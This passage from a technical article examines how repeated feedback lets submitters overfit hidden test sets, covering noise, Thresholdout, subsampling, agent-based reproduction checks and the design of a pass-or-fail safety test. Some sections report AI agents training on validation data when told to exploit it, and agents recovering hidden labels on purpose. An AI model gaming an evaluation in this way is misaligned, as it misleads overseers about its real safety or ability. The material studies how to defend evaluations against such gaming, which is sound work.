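*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple argument that differential privacy keeps every reported score accurate, which a bound on average inflation does not guarantee. Suppose the operator has given all the replies, and someone then redraws the test set from the sets that could have produced them, each weighted by its probability given the replies. The replies must be just as accurate on the redrawn set, so they must lie close to the average score over those sets. Differential privacy ensures that this average is close to the true score, because the replies barely change what an observer should expect of any one item.

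### The test size at which noise wins

The constants in these results are large. The table shows roughly how many replies an operator can give if every reported score must be within 10 points of the true score, at 95% confidence. The middle column is for scores rounded to steps of about 2 points, and is calculated by counting bits. The last column is for scores with added noise that has a standard deviation of about 1 point, and is calculated by combining a bound by Rogers and colleagues on the squared error with the usual tail of the normal distribution.

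| Test items | A separate batch for each reply | Rounded scores | Noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 118 | 205 | 67 |
| 150,000 | 317 | 618 | 577 |
| 500,000 | 948 | 2,060 | 5,700 |
| 5,000,000 | 7,900 | 20,600 | 447,000 |

Adding noise starts to outperform separate batches at about 85,000 items and 190 replies, and rounding at about 160,000 items and 670 replies. The squared-error bound weakens quickly as the operator requires more confidence, and at 99% confidence the formula of Jung and colleagues does better. Under that formula, noise starts to outperform rounding at about 440,000 items and 1,800 replies.

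On the 5,000-prompt test, noise is the wrong choice if the operator wants to guarantee the accuracy of the reported scores. Fifty noisy scores are guaranteed only to within 29 points, compared with 15 points for scores rounded to steps of 4 points. A sharper proof could narrow this gap only to a limited extent, because Rogers and colleagues designed a hostile query strategy for 5,000 data points that caused an error within a factor of 2.5 of their bound, even with 50,000 queries.

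Noise looks much better if the replies only guide the submitter and the operator judges the final model by its exact score, which stays private. The noise can then be heavy without affecting the operator's decision. Under the assumptions of Rogers and colleagues, $k$ replies with normal noise reveal at most $k/(2n\sigma^2)$ natural units of mutual information. Fifty replies with 5-point noise therefore reveal at most 2 units, which gives the final model's exact score a margin of 7.4 points at 95% confidence. That is about half the margin for whole-percent scores.

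### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, a rule by Dwork and colleagues, saves noise for the submissions that need it. The submitter has a training set, and the operator has access to both that and the hidden test set. The operator chooses a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget $B$, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the model's score on the training set and on the hidden test set.
2. Compare the gap between them with the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
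3. If the gap is smaller, reply with the training score. The submitter already knew this number and learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, reply with the hidden score plus fresh noise, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop when the budget reaches zero.

SparseValidate uses the same kind of budget but doesn't return a corrected score. Without the noise in step 2, a submitter could search for the exact point at which the reply switches, as in the search for a pass mark.

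Dwork and colleagues' theorem covers $m$ submissions, an error margin $\varepsilon$ and an acceptable risk $\delta$. The threshold is $3\varepsilon/4$, and the noise is much smaller than $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every reply is within $\varepsilon$ of the true score until the submitter has sent $B$ models whose training scores are off by more than $\varepsilon/2$, provided that the number of test items is at least of order

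$$\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(m/\delta)/\varepsilon\big)}\right\}.$$

The number of submissions appears only inside logarithms, so in principle it can be exponentially large in $n$, as long as $B$ grows more slowly than $n^2$.

The constants again make the theorem unusable on an ordinary test. For 1,000 submissions, a budget of three mistakes, a 10-point margin and 95% confidence, the published formulas require about 5.2 million hidden items. For as many submissions and mistakes, guess-and-check needs 5,000 items for an 8-point margin.

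Dwork and colleagues also tested the rule on artificial data, using much less noise than the theorem requires. They generated 20,000 cases with 10,000 attributes each, labeled every case at random, and split the cases equally between a training set and a holdout. Because the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each. Of these, the analyst chose the attributes with the strongest training correlations and let them vote on the label.

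With an ordinary holdout and 500 chosen attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training and holdout sets. The holdout score didn't reveal the overfitting because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes. With Thresholdout, set to a threshold of 4 points and noise of 1 point, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 points, because Thresholdout returns the training score whenever the gap between the training and holdout scores is below the threshold. Dwork and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times.

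A second version of the experiment checked that Thresholdout doesn't hide real patterns. In this version, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, and a classifier that used exactly those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout. Both versions tested only one fixed two-step strategy, so the results are little evidence of how the rule would hold up against a submitter who tries to exploit it.

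Rogers and colleagues obtained usable guarantees by using one method to limit overfitting and another to prove how accurate the answers were. In their simulations, where most queries were random, Thresholdout alone kept all 40,000 answers within 10 points once there were more than 5,000 data points, but no theorem guaranteed anything useful at that size. The guarantees came from Guess-and-check. With noisy scores as its predictions, it outperformed both separate batches and rounding from about 2,000 data points. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.5% made almost no difference.

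### Scoring each submission on a random subsample

Drawing test items at random can replace the added noise. In Blanc (2024), *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, each query uses $w$ items drawn at random from the hidden test set and returns one of $r$ possible values. The operator makes a new draw for every query and doesn't reveal which items it contains. For $k$ adaptive queries, the replies stay representative of the population with high probability if the test set has at least on the order of

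$$n \ge w\sqrt{kr}$$

items. Fresh items for every query would take $wk$. Ten thousand pass-or-fail replies on 10 items each would need 100,000 fresh items, whereas $w\sqrt{kr}$ is about 1,400, before a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

Blanc also proves a bound with an explicit constant. If query $t$ uses $w_t$ items and has $r_t$ possible replies, the mutual information between the test set and the replies is at most

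$$\frac{4}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{k} w_t\,(r_t - 1)\right].$$

A pass-or-fail reply based on all 5,000 prompts reveals at most one bit of information, or 0.69 nats. A reply based on 500 random prompts reveals at most 0.4 nats, and one based on 100 reveals at most 0.08. Above about 866 random prompts, the subsampling bound exceeds one bit, so it is no better than the limit from counting the two possible replies.

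The number of possible replies matters as much as the size of the subsample. Suppose the operator wants to report a whole percentage based on 100 prompts. A single reply with 101 possible values reveals up to 8 units by Blanc's formula, which is more than the 4.6-unit limit from counting possible replies. But the operator can also treat the score as the average of 100 separate votes, drawing one prompt for each vote, running the model on it and recording "safe" or "unsafe". Each vote uses one prompt and has two possible values, so all 100 together reveal at most 0.08 units.

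Fifty submissions scored in this way reveal at most 4 units. The table compares the resulting guarantees for the final model's exact, private score on the 5,000-prompt test:

| Fifty replies of this kind | Average inflation at most | Margin at 95% | Margin at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole percent, all prompts | 15.2 | 15.3 | 15.4 |
| Average of 100 random votes | 2.0 | 9.7 | 21.7 |
| Exact score plus 5-point normal noise | 1.4 | 7.4 | 16.4 |
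| Pass or fail, all prompts | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

At 95% confidence, random votes give a smaller margin than whole-percent scores, and the submitter still sees a percentage. At 99%, this advantage disappears because the margins are derived from mutual information, which only weakly limits the chance of rare bad runs. Blanc proves another guarantee for the voting method that depends only logarithmically on the acceptable risk, but doesn't give explicit constants. An operator who needs very high confidence on a test of this size should still use pass-or-fail replies.

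A score from 100 votes is less precise, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points for a model that handles 93% of prompts safely. But the operator runs the model on at most 100 prompts instead of 5,000, which matters when each run is expensive. The operator can also stop early if the first votes show that the model is far below the standard. Only the total number of votes over all submissions counts, so stopping early leaves more votes for later submissions.

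### A limit near $n^2$ queries

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient method can accurately answer slightly more than $n^3$ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to order $n^2$. Adding noise allows accurate answers to about $n^2$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, so no efficient method can do much better in the worst case. Both proofs assume that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on these functions.

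The attack resembles a method for tracing pirated films, in which a company gives every customer a copy with different hidden marks. In Steinke and Ullman's version, each query marks every possible test item plus or minus. Encryption prevents the operator from reading the marks of items outside the hidden test set, so the answers depend on the items inside it. After enough queries, the analyst can identify those items and then ask a question whose answer on them differs sharply from its answer in the population.

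Unlike a real submitter, this analyst knows the whole population in advance. The limit is also too high to matter in practice, since $n^2$ is 25 million for 5,000 items, while the error margins become useless after a few hundred detailed replies.

The Ladder avoids the limit by tracking only the best score, and Thresholdout does so by guaranteeing accurate answers only until the overfitting budget runs out.

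Researchers have not settled whether other methods could reduce the error further. In *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, Lyu and Talwar (2024) studied populations with a known, finite number of possible items, where slow algorithms can answer far more than $n^2$ queries. They proved that the best methods based on differential privacy are optimal up to a logarithmic factor if the answers must be close to both the measured and the true score. If the answers need only be close to the true score, which is all a test operator cares about, the paper's lower bound on the number of test items is smaller by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$, so better methods may still be possible.

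### What noise costs the operator

Noisy scores are harder to explain and defend than exact ones. If one model is truly 1 point better than another and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the worse model gets the higher score about a quarter of the time. A team that submits the same file twice gets two different results and may reasonably ask which is correct. As with rounding, the operator can use the exact scores for the final ranking, but publishing them while testing continues would remove the protection. Random subsamples are easier to explain, since most people understand a test on 100 randomly chosen prompts.

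Submitters can also average the noise away. If the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging the scores of 100 copies of a model reduces it to 0.1. To find one label on a 5,000-item test, a submitter has to detect a change of 0.02 points. The submitter needs about 20,000 copies of each version for that change to equal two standard deviations. The guarantees allow for this only if the operator counts every copy as a separate reply and chooses the noise for that total. An operator who sets the noise for 50 replies and then answers 5,000 has to account for a hundred times as much mutual information. Returning the stored reply to exact copies saves only part of the budget, because copies with trivial changes still count.

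The random numbers also have to stay secret. If the submitter can guess the evaluation program's seed, they can subtract the noise and recover the exact score. The operator can't rely on randomness in the model's own responses either, because the submitter can remove it by sending a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

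## Checking afterwards whether the protection held

A query budget limits how far a measured score can drift from the true score, but an operator may also want to know how far it actually drifted. To check this most directly, the operator can reserve a second set of prompts at the start, give no feedback from it during the test, and score the final submission on it once.

### An untouched second set

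Suppose the final model handles 94.6% of the 5,000 hidden prompts safely, but only 4,650 of the 5,000 prompts in the second set, or 93.0%. None of the feedback depended on the second set, so the team can analyze that score as if it had fixed the model in advance. The exact binomial interval, which is tighter than Hoeffding's here, runs from 92.3% to 93.7% at 95% confidence. The hidden-set score of 94.6% is therefore 0.9 to 2.3 points too high.

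Some of that could be luck, since a model that nobody tuned can also score a little too high. Roelofs and colleagues checked for this in their study of Kaggle contests. They pooled a submission's mistakes on both sets and calculated how often a random split of the items would produce as large a gap. Here the model fails on 270 hidden prompts and 350 in the second set. A random split would put about 310 failures in each half, with a standard deviation of 12. It would produce a gap this large about once in 1,000 tries, so the replies probably helped the team fit the hidden prompts.

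The second set can be smaller than the hidden test set, but then only larger gaps stand out. These figures are for 5,000 hidden prompts and a model that handles about 93% of prompts safely:

| Prompts in the second set | 95% margin for the true score (points) | Gap that luck alone exceeds 5% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The second score is also the better basis for a final decision, because its margin of error doesn't depend on how many replies the team received. The query budget still matters, because misleading replies can lead a team to pursue improvements that don't exist, and the team can learn this from the second set only when the work is over.

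The second set can be used only once, because a result that the team sees before revising its model becomes feedback. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to AI agents that design training data, and requires fresh held-out data for any revision made after seeing a result. An operator can use the second set to choose among 20 finalists, but must widen the Hoeffding margin from 1.9 points to 2.6.

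Both sets should come from a random split of one pool, because prompts the operator collects later may be harder or easier. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate photographs. The sets differed in how consistently human labellers had matched each photograph to its class. Average accuracy was 12 points lower on one set than on the original test set and 2 points higher on another, and differences of that size would hide most overfitting.

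### Rip van Winkle's Razor

An operator without a second set can examine the winning method instead. If the method can be described briefly, it can't contain much information about the test items, no matter how many replies were used to develop it.

The length of a description depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, imagine a referee who knew everything about the field until the test set was created and has been asleep ever since. From a description of the model and the training data, the referee must build a model that performs as well as the original. The description length is the smallest number of bits that makes this possible.

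Ideas older than the test set take few bits to describe. The referee understands "train with momentum 0.9" because momentum was already a standard technique when the test set was created. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a neural network, came later and may have become popular because it raised scores on that test set. The description therefore has to define it, which takes about 100 bits.

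The argument for transcripts also applies here because the referee knows nothing about the test items, but the number of bits now measures the finished method instead of the replies.

Arora and Zhang applied the idea to two image classifiers, using 50,000 ImageNet test images. An image counts as an error only if the right class is not among the classifier's five best guesses.

| Classifier | Measured error | Description length | Upper limit on true error, 95% confidence |
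|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 to 1,032 bits | 7.39% to 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 to 980 bits | 8.08% to 10.35% |

So the test could understate ResNet-152's error by at most 2.9 to 5.0 points. Counting replies could never have given such a limit. In the 2021 talk *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning*, Arora estimated that researchers had tried 10 million to 100 million models on the ImageNet test.

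The ranges reflect choices that Arora and Zhang had to make because the referee is hypothetical. They counted English as either one bit per character or ten bits per word. The second figure assumes that someone could write a technical vocabulary of 875 words for deep learning, as the aviation industry has done for maintenance manuals. They also calculated each length with and without the assumption that the referee knew AlexNet, a 2012 network whose design may have been independent of these test images. For ResNet-152, the longest description has more than twice as many bits as the shortest, but the limit on the error is only 2.1 points higher.

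### A fresh agent as the referee

An AI agent, unlike a human expert, can start again with no memory of earlier work. Bertran and colleagues used this to turn the imaginary referee into an experiment:

1. An agent develops a model in the usual way, with full scores from the hidden test set.
2. Another agent reads the logs and the best code, and describes the method in at most 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words.
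3. A fresh agent receives this description and the training data, but not the hidden test set, the code or the logs. It builds and trains its own model.
4. The researchers score the rebuilt model on the hidden test set and compare it with the original.

They repeated the last three steps for every model that had set a new best score. A rebuilt model passed if the original's score was no more than 5% better in relative terms, and 38 of 41 passed. Allowing 64 tokens gave the same result. The three failures were on the image tasks ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the prompts left out too much detail. One recipe for training a language model, with about 30 changes from the defaults, still worked when the agent had only 16 tokens to describe it. With eight tokens, the prompt left out the batch size and other settings, and performance fell sharply.

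Fresh agents with a blank prompt did only about as well as the original agents' first attempts, so the descriptions helped. On film reviews and census income, however, first attempts were already good enough to pass. Agents with blank prompts came within 5%, in relative terms, of the final models in the one-bit runs. If the full-score runs ended at similar levels, the eight checkpoints from these tasks provide little evidence about whether the method fitted into the prompt. The gene-expression task is more informative, since agents with blank prompts reached only 61.8%, 13 points below the final one-bit model.

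To see whether the test could fail, the researchers applied it to the agents that had direct access to the validation data and instructions to exploit it, this time allowing descriptions of up to 128 tokens. For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 items, or added wrong labels that rewarded memorisation. The agents soon began training on the validation examples.

| | Rebuilt model fell short | Rebuilt model matched |
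|---|---|---|
| Original overfitted by more than 10% | 38 | 0 |
| Other originals | 6 | 58 |

Every overfitted model failed to reproduce, but so did 6 of the 64 others. In this experiment, 37% of the models had overfitted. If only 5% had, the same rates would make roughly two-thirds of the failures false alarms. A failure to reproduce is therefore a good reason to look closer, but not proof of overfitting.

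### What a successful rebuild certifies

The formal guarantee covers the rebuilt model, not the original. An operator who needs the guarantee can approve the rebuilt model instead, if it is good enough.

The guarantee is also weak on a small test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, messages of up to 32 tokens can carry about 550 bits, which gives a margin of 19.6 points on 5,000 items and 6.2 points on 50,000. Most strings of tokens are nonsense that no agent would write, so the messages actually carry less information, but Bertran and colleagues leave open how to count it. The one-bit ladder gives the original model a margin of 4.7 points on 5,000 items.

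A short description also leaves room for modest overfitting. The team with 40 useless tweaks gained a false 3.2 points by keeping the lucky ones. A list of which tweaks to keep takes 40 bits, which in principle fits into three tokens. A fresh agent following that list would build the same model with the same false gain, so the rebuild would succeed. Naming the best of 1,000 random seeds takes only ten bits. Reproduction therefore catches models that have heavily overfitted to the test set, such as those in the stress test, but a second set of 5,000 prompts would very probably expose the false 3.2-point gain as well.

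Reproduction can't detect test items that were in the agents' pretraining data, because both the original agent and the fresh one would have been trained on them. Bertran and colleagues think such contamination is unlikely in their experiments, because the agents improved gradually and the rebuilt models got worse when the prompts became very short.

### How often ordinary reuse has misled

Studies of heavily reused test sets have mostly found far less overfitting than the worst-case bounds allow. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Apart from varying the labelling, they followed the original procedures as closely as they could. They then rescored about a decade of published models on the new images, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

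Overfitting is a poor explanation for those drops. Each point of progress on the old images was accompanied by 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the ranking of the models barely changed. If researchers had been fitting the old test images, later models should have gained little on the new ones. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11.0 points for a method from before the era of deep networks and by 10.7 for the best network. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder, but acknowledged that the pattern doesn't exclude overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by about the same amount.

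Kaggle contests avoid the problem of unequal difficulty because their public and private test items usually come from one random split. Roelofs and colleagues surveyed 120 contests and looked most closely at 34 that used accuracy as the score. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the gap between public and private scores was typically under 1 point. The contest with the most submissions had 35,247 of them and about 249,000 public test items. Treating all those scores as a single transcript, at five decimals each, gives a margin of about 90 points.

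The exceptions included one contest with only 90 public test items and another with about 4,000 brain recordings in total, from seven people. In the four contests with the most submissions, the top entries also had larger gaps than teams' first entries, relative to what random splits would produce. Some adaptive overfitting probably occurred, but it was small.

One explanation is that competitors submit similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) develops this idea, and Bertran and colleagues summarise its main result as a bound that tightens when models agree on most items. If two unrelated models are each 80% accurate, one is right and the other wrong on 32% of items. On a 5,000-item test, chance then moves the difference between their scores by about 0.8 points. If they differ in this way on only 5% of items, chance moves it by about 0.3 points, so selecting the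 top scorer overstates its accuracy by less. Arora and Zhang object that the calculation also needs an assumption about models' mistakes on hard examples that is difficult to verify.

Tests with many classes are harder to overfit, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed in 2019. A wrong answer reveals the right one when there are only two classes, but it rules out just one option when there are 1,000, and nearly all random guesses among 1,000 classes are wrong. On 5,000 items, the score of a random submission has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points with two classes and less than 0.05 with 1,000. This helps to explain the results on ImageNet, but the advantage doesn't extend to tests with two possible answers per item.

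### Noisy evaluation and unlucky tuning

Earlier researchers found that AI research agents got worse results when they searched for longer, and attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested that explanation on 30 Kaggle contests. Their agents first worked as earlier ones had, computing their own validation scores on splits that could change between attempts. The average result beat about 57% of the human leaderboard after 24 hours and was no better after 72 hours.

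The researchers then divided the labelled data once, into 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. A separate program did all the scoring and kept the labels of the last two parts hidden. With this setup, the average result rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours.

Performance on the real test kept rising when the final submission was chosen by its search score, whereas overfitting to the search data should have made that rule work less and less well. Choosing on the untouched 10% instead made only a marginal difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier decline to noisy evaluation, in which lucky splits and bugs in the scoring code promoted inferior candidates, but they warn that true overfitting could still appear as agents get more compute. The new procedure changed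 several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The results are less reassuring for smaller datasets. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed large collections of runs in which a program had tried many settings for a learning algorithm and kept the one with the best validation score. They call it overtuning when the chosen settings do worse on separate test data than an earlier choice from the same run. After excluding runs in which tuning had brought almost no improvement, they found no overtuning in about 60% of the rest and severe overtuning in about 10%, meaning that the final choice was worse than the first settings tried.

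The rate varied between collections, from almost none to more than half of all runs. In the collection that Schneider and colleagues studied most closely, datasets had 500 to 5,000 examples, and a simple split left only a fifth of those for validation. Using more data and averaging scores over several splits both reduced overtuning. Tasks with two classes were more prone to it than tasks with many, although the two kinds often used different scoring metrics.

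Most of these runs tried settings at random or from a fixed grid, so they show the harm from picking a setting that scored well by luck, not the harm from adapting to feedback. Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with two adaptive programs. The adaptive programs overtuned slightly more often, but when they did, the damage was about a quarter smaller. Adapting to feedback also helps a search find settings that are really better, so it isn't always harmful.

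Ding and colleagues report results consistent with overfitting in more capable agents. The agents chose training examples for a language model and saw its score on one year's problems from a mathematics contest. Late in the search, that score rose from 47.8% to 54.4%, averaged over three runs. Over the same period, the score on the next year's problems, which the agents never saw, fell from a peak of 46.7% to 41.1%. This evidence is weak because each year has only 30 problems, so the fall amounts to fewer than two problems per run. The two years may also differ in difficulty, and a peak identified afterwards is likely to include some luck.

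### Whether to relax the limits

Some researchers conclude that operators can worry less about overfitting. According to *train test split* (2025), a blog post about Recht's work, it is "incredibly hard to adaptively overfit to a test set" and the theoretical bounds are "wildly conservative". Limits on feedback also deprive honest teams of information they could use. On this view, an operator with a large test set should give full scores and use a second set to catch the rare case of overfitting.

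The argument for keeping the limits is that overfitting has been rare partly because of the habits of the people who submitted, and not only because of the number of classes and the size of the tests. Recht and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the usual way of training neural networks produces only a narrow range of models. But a capable agent can write any program, submit thousands of variants, and combine small gains that a human would ignore. Some agents have already recovered hidden labels on purpose. The past record is therefore weak evidence of how such an agent will behave when its reward depends on the score.

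Neither side can cite an experiment that would settle the question. Such an experiment would give very capable agents months of detailed feedback on one random half of a large hidden test, then score their final models on the untouched half. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' main experiments did not overfit when given full scores, but they had neutral instructions and at most a few hundred attempts.

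For now, the case for limits is stronger when the test is small, the items have two possible answers, or the submitter gains a lot from a high score. None of the reassuring studies covers that combination. An operator who wants to relax a strict budget can do so in steps, using fresh test items each time and checking the gap on a second set before going further. A small gap under a strict budget isn't enough to justify removing the budget, because the budget may have kept the gap small.

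## Applying the limits to a safety score

A safety test that determines whether a company may deploy a model has two of the features that call for strict limits: every response is either safe or unsafe, and the company gains a lot by passing. A separate difficulty is that the failures the test is meant to detect may be very rare.

Suppose a model's true failure rate must be below 1%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.9 points for one model on 5,000 prompts, so it can't rule out a true failure rate of 1.9% even if the model fails on none of them. The inequality is too loose for scores this close to 100%, and the operator needs a tighter bound.

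### A margin for rare failures

The probability that a model with a true failure rate of $p$ has no failures on $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. If the true rate is 0.1%, the probability of no failures on 5,000 prompts is 0.7%.

For a model with some failures, we need the probability that it fails on at most $m$ prompts when its true rate would produce more. Let $F$ be the number of failures and $q = m/n$. For any $z$ between 0 and 1, the average of $z^F$ is $(1-p+pz)^n$, because each prompt independently contributes a factor of $z$ with probability $p$ and a factor of 1 otherwise. Whenever $F \le m$, $z^F$ is at least $z^m$, so

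$$\Pr[F \le m] \le z^{-m}(1-p+pz)^n.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $z = \frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}$. Substituting this value gives

$$\Pr[F \le m] \le e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. Bertran and colleagues used this tighter formula for classification. For their final CIFAR-10 model, it shrinks the margin from 4.7 points in each direction to 2.5 points below the measured score and 2.0 above.

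Feedback enters through the union bound, as before. If $\hat{q}$ is the measured failure rate after $b$ bits of feedback, the upper limit on the true rate is the largest $p$ that satisfies

$$n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat{q}\|p) \le b\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta).$$

With no observed failures, $\mathrm{KL}(0\|p)$ is $-\ln(1-p)$, which is almost equal to $p$ when $p$ is small. The upper limit is then roughly

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{n}.$$

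The square root has disappeared, so each extra bit now raises the limit by the same amount. These are the upper limits on the true failure rate for 5,000 prompts at 95% confidence:

| Observed failures | No feedback | 5 bits | 30 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0.49% |
| 25 (0.5%) | 0.82% | 0.98% | 1.55% |
| 50 (1%) | 1.43% | 1.63% | 2.32% |
| 350 (7%) | 8.0% | 8.4% | 9.8% |

For a model with no observed failures, 30 bits of feedback raise the upper limit on the failure rate nearly sevenfold. The increase is only 0.42 percentage points, much smaller than the 4.9-point margin that Hoeffding's formula gives for 30 bits. But if the deployed model receives a million requests of this kind, the limit on unsafe responses rises from about 740 to about 4,900. At a measured failure rate of 7%, the same 30 bits raise the limit by less than a quarter.

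Feedback therefore adds many prompts to the test when the required failure rate is very low. To show that a model with no observed failures has a true failure rate below 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,700 prompts without feedback and about 24,500 after 30 bits of feedback. Each additional bit requires another 693 prompts.

### A design for a 1% failure limit

An operator who requires a true failure rate below 1%, at 95% confidence, could run the 5,000-prompt test as follows:

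1. Collect 15,000 prompts, remove near-copies, and split them at random into a practice set, a hidden test set and a final set of 5,000 each.
2. Give the team the practice set and the written standard for judging responses.
3. Accept up to 30 submissions. Reply "pass" if a model fails on at most 25 hidden prompts and "fail" otherwise, and stop at the first pass.
4. Score the model that passed once on the final set. If it fails on at most 32 of those prompts, approve it and publish the result.

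If the model fails the last step, the operator needs new hidden and final prompts for any further attempt, because reusing the old ones would break the rule that the test stops at the first pass.

That rule keeps the cost of 30 submissions down to 5 bits, since there are only 31 possible transcripts. The number of failures the operator can tolerate depends heavily on the feedback:

| Feedback before the deciding score | Bits | Most failures allowed in 5,000 |
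|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32 |
| Up to 30 submissions, stopping at the first pass | 5 | 25 |
| Thirty pass-or-fail replies | 30 | 9 |
| Four exact scores | 49 | 3 |

After 68 bits, even a model with no failures could not meet the requirement.

An overall limit of 25 failures could hide a serious weakness. If the prompts cover 12 hazards equally, all 25 failures might concern one hazard, giving it a failure rate of 6%. The operator can set a separate limit for each hazard and also require the model to answer most of a set of harmless prompts. Adding these conditions for a pass doesn't use more bits, because the team still receives a single word. If the published statement makes several claims, however, the operator has to divide the 5% risk among them.

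Suppose the approved model fails on 20 of the 5,000 final prompts. The operator can then publish a statement such as this:

> This version of the model gave 20 unsafe responses to 5,000 prompts drawn at random from our pool. Nobody had received feedback on these prompts. We are 95% confident that our evaluator would judge fewer than 0.7% of the model's responses to prompts from this pool unsafe.

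The statement specifies the version, the pool and the evaluator because the calculation applies only to them. The statement doesn't depend on the bit count, since the final set gave no feedback. Without a final set, the operator could claim only that the rate is below 1%, and would also have to explain the submission limits. The hidden test still matters because it keeps the team from using up the final set on a model that isn't ready.

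### A false pass against a false fail

The hidden test's pass mark is half the required failure rate, so it rejects many models that meet the requirement. The table gives the chance that a single submission passes when the mark is 25 failures and when it is 50, which equals the requirement.

| True failure rate | Mark at 25 failures | Mark at 50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 99% | over 99.9% |
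| 0.5% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7% | 5% | 99% |
| 1.0% | under 0.01% | 54% |
| 1.2% | under 0.01% | 11% |

If the mark is 50, a team whose models all have a true rate of 1.2% needs only one lucky result to pass. If the 30 scores were independent, there would be a 97% chance of at least one submission passing. In practice the versions would share many failures, so the risk would be lower, but the operator could not know by how much.

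A false fail uses up one of the team's submissions and creates some extra work, while a false pass puts an unsafe model into use with a misleading certificate. This difference is a good reason to place the mark well below the requirement. But a false fail can also cause harm if the company keeps using an older, less safe model in the meantime. An operator worried about this might accept a higher risk of a false pass, but would gain little, because reducing the confidence from 95% to 80% raises the mark only from 25 failures to 28.

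Using exact binomial probabilities helps more, because the KL formula slightly overstates the probability of a lucky score. The exact calculation allows a pass mark of 30 failures at 95% confidence. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would then pass 86% of the time instead of 55%. More prompts reduce both kinds of error. With 20,000 hidden prompts, the KL formula allows a measured failure rate of 0.74% instead of 0.5%.

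### Telling developers what failed

A safety score such as "fail" doesn't show developers what to fix. They need to see the prompt, the response and the evaluator's reason for rejecting it. From these they might learn, for example, that the model refuses direct requests for weapons instructions but supplies them inside a short story.

Providing that information from the hidden test set would use up the whole budget at once. A list of the 25 failed prompts out of 5,000, even one that gives only their numbers, carries up to 223 bits because there are so many possible lists. That is more than three times the amount at which even a perfect score stops being enough. Showing the text of the prompts is worse, because the team can train on them directly.

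The operator can't fix the problem by removing the 25 failed prompts from the test, because the list also shows that the model passed the other 4,975. If the team submitted the same model again, it would score 100%. Even a pass-or-fail result for each of 12 hazards uses 12 bits per submission, and six such replies exceed the limit.

The practice set solves this problem because its prompts come from the same pool and no guarantee depends on them. The team can look at every failure as often as it likes. A kind of prompt that causes failures in the hidden set will probably also appear in the practice set, unless it is very rare. Once the team has trained on the practice failures, the practice score will look too good, so it helps to set aside part of the practice set for checking.

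Rare failures limit what a team can learn from a practice set. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% fails on about 25 of 5,000 practice prompts, enough for the team to read and sort by hand. At 0.1%, it fails on only about five, so the team needs a larger practice set or deliberately harder prompts. The team can write the harder prompts itself, since practice prompts don't have to represent the population.

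### AILuminate's hidden prompts and grades

MLCommons built AILuminate in a similar way. It lists the main safety benchmark as version 1.0, with results in English and French. It lists a separate draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, as version 0.5. Version 1.1 added the French prompts, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025).

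*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the practice and official sets each contain 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards. Some prompts imitate users who ask for harmful help directly, and others imitate users who know simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons also keeps prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set and use to look for overfitting.

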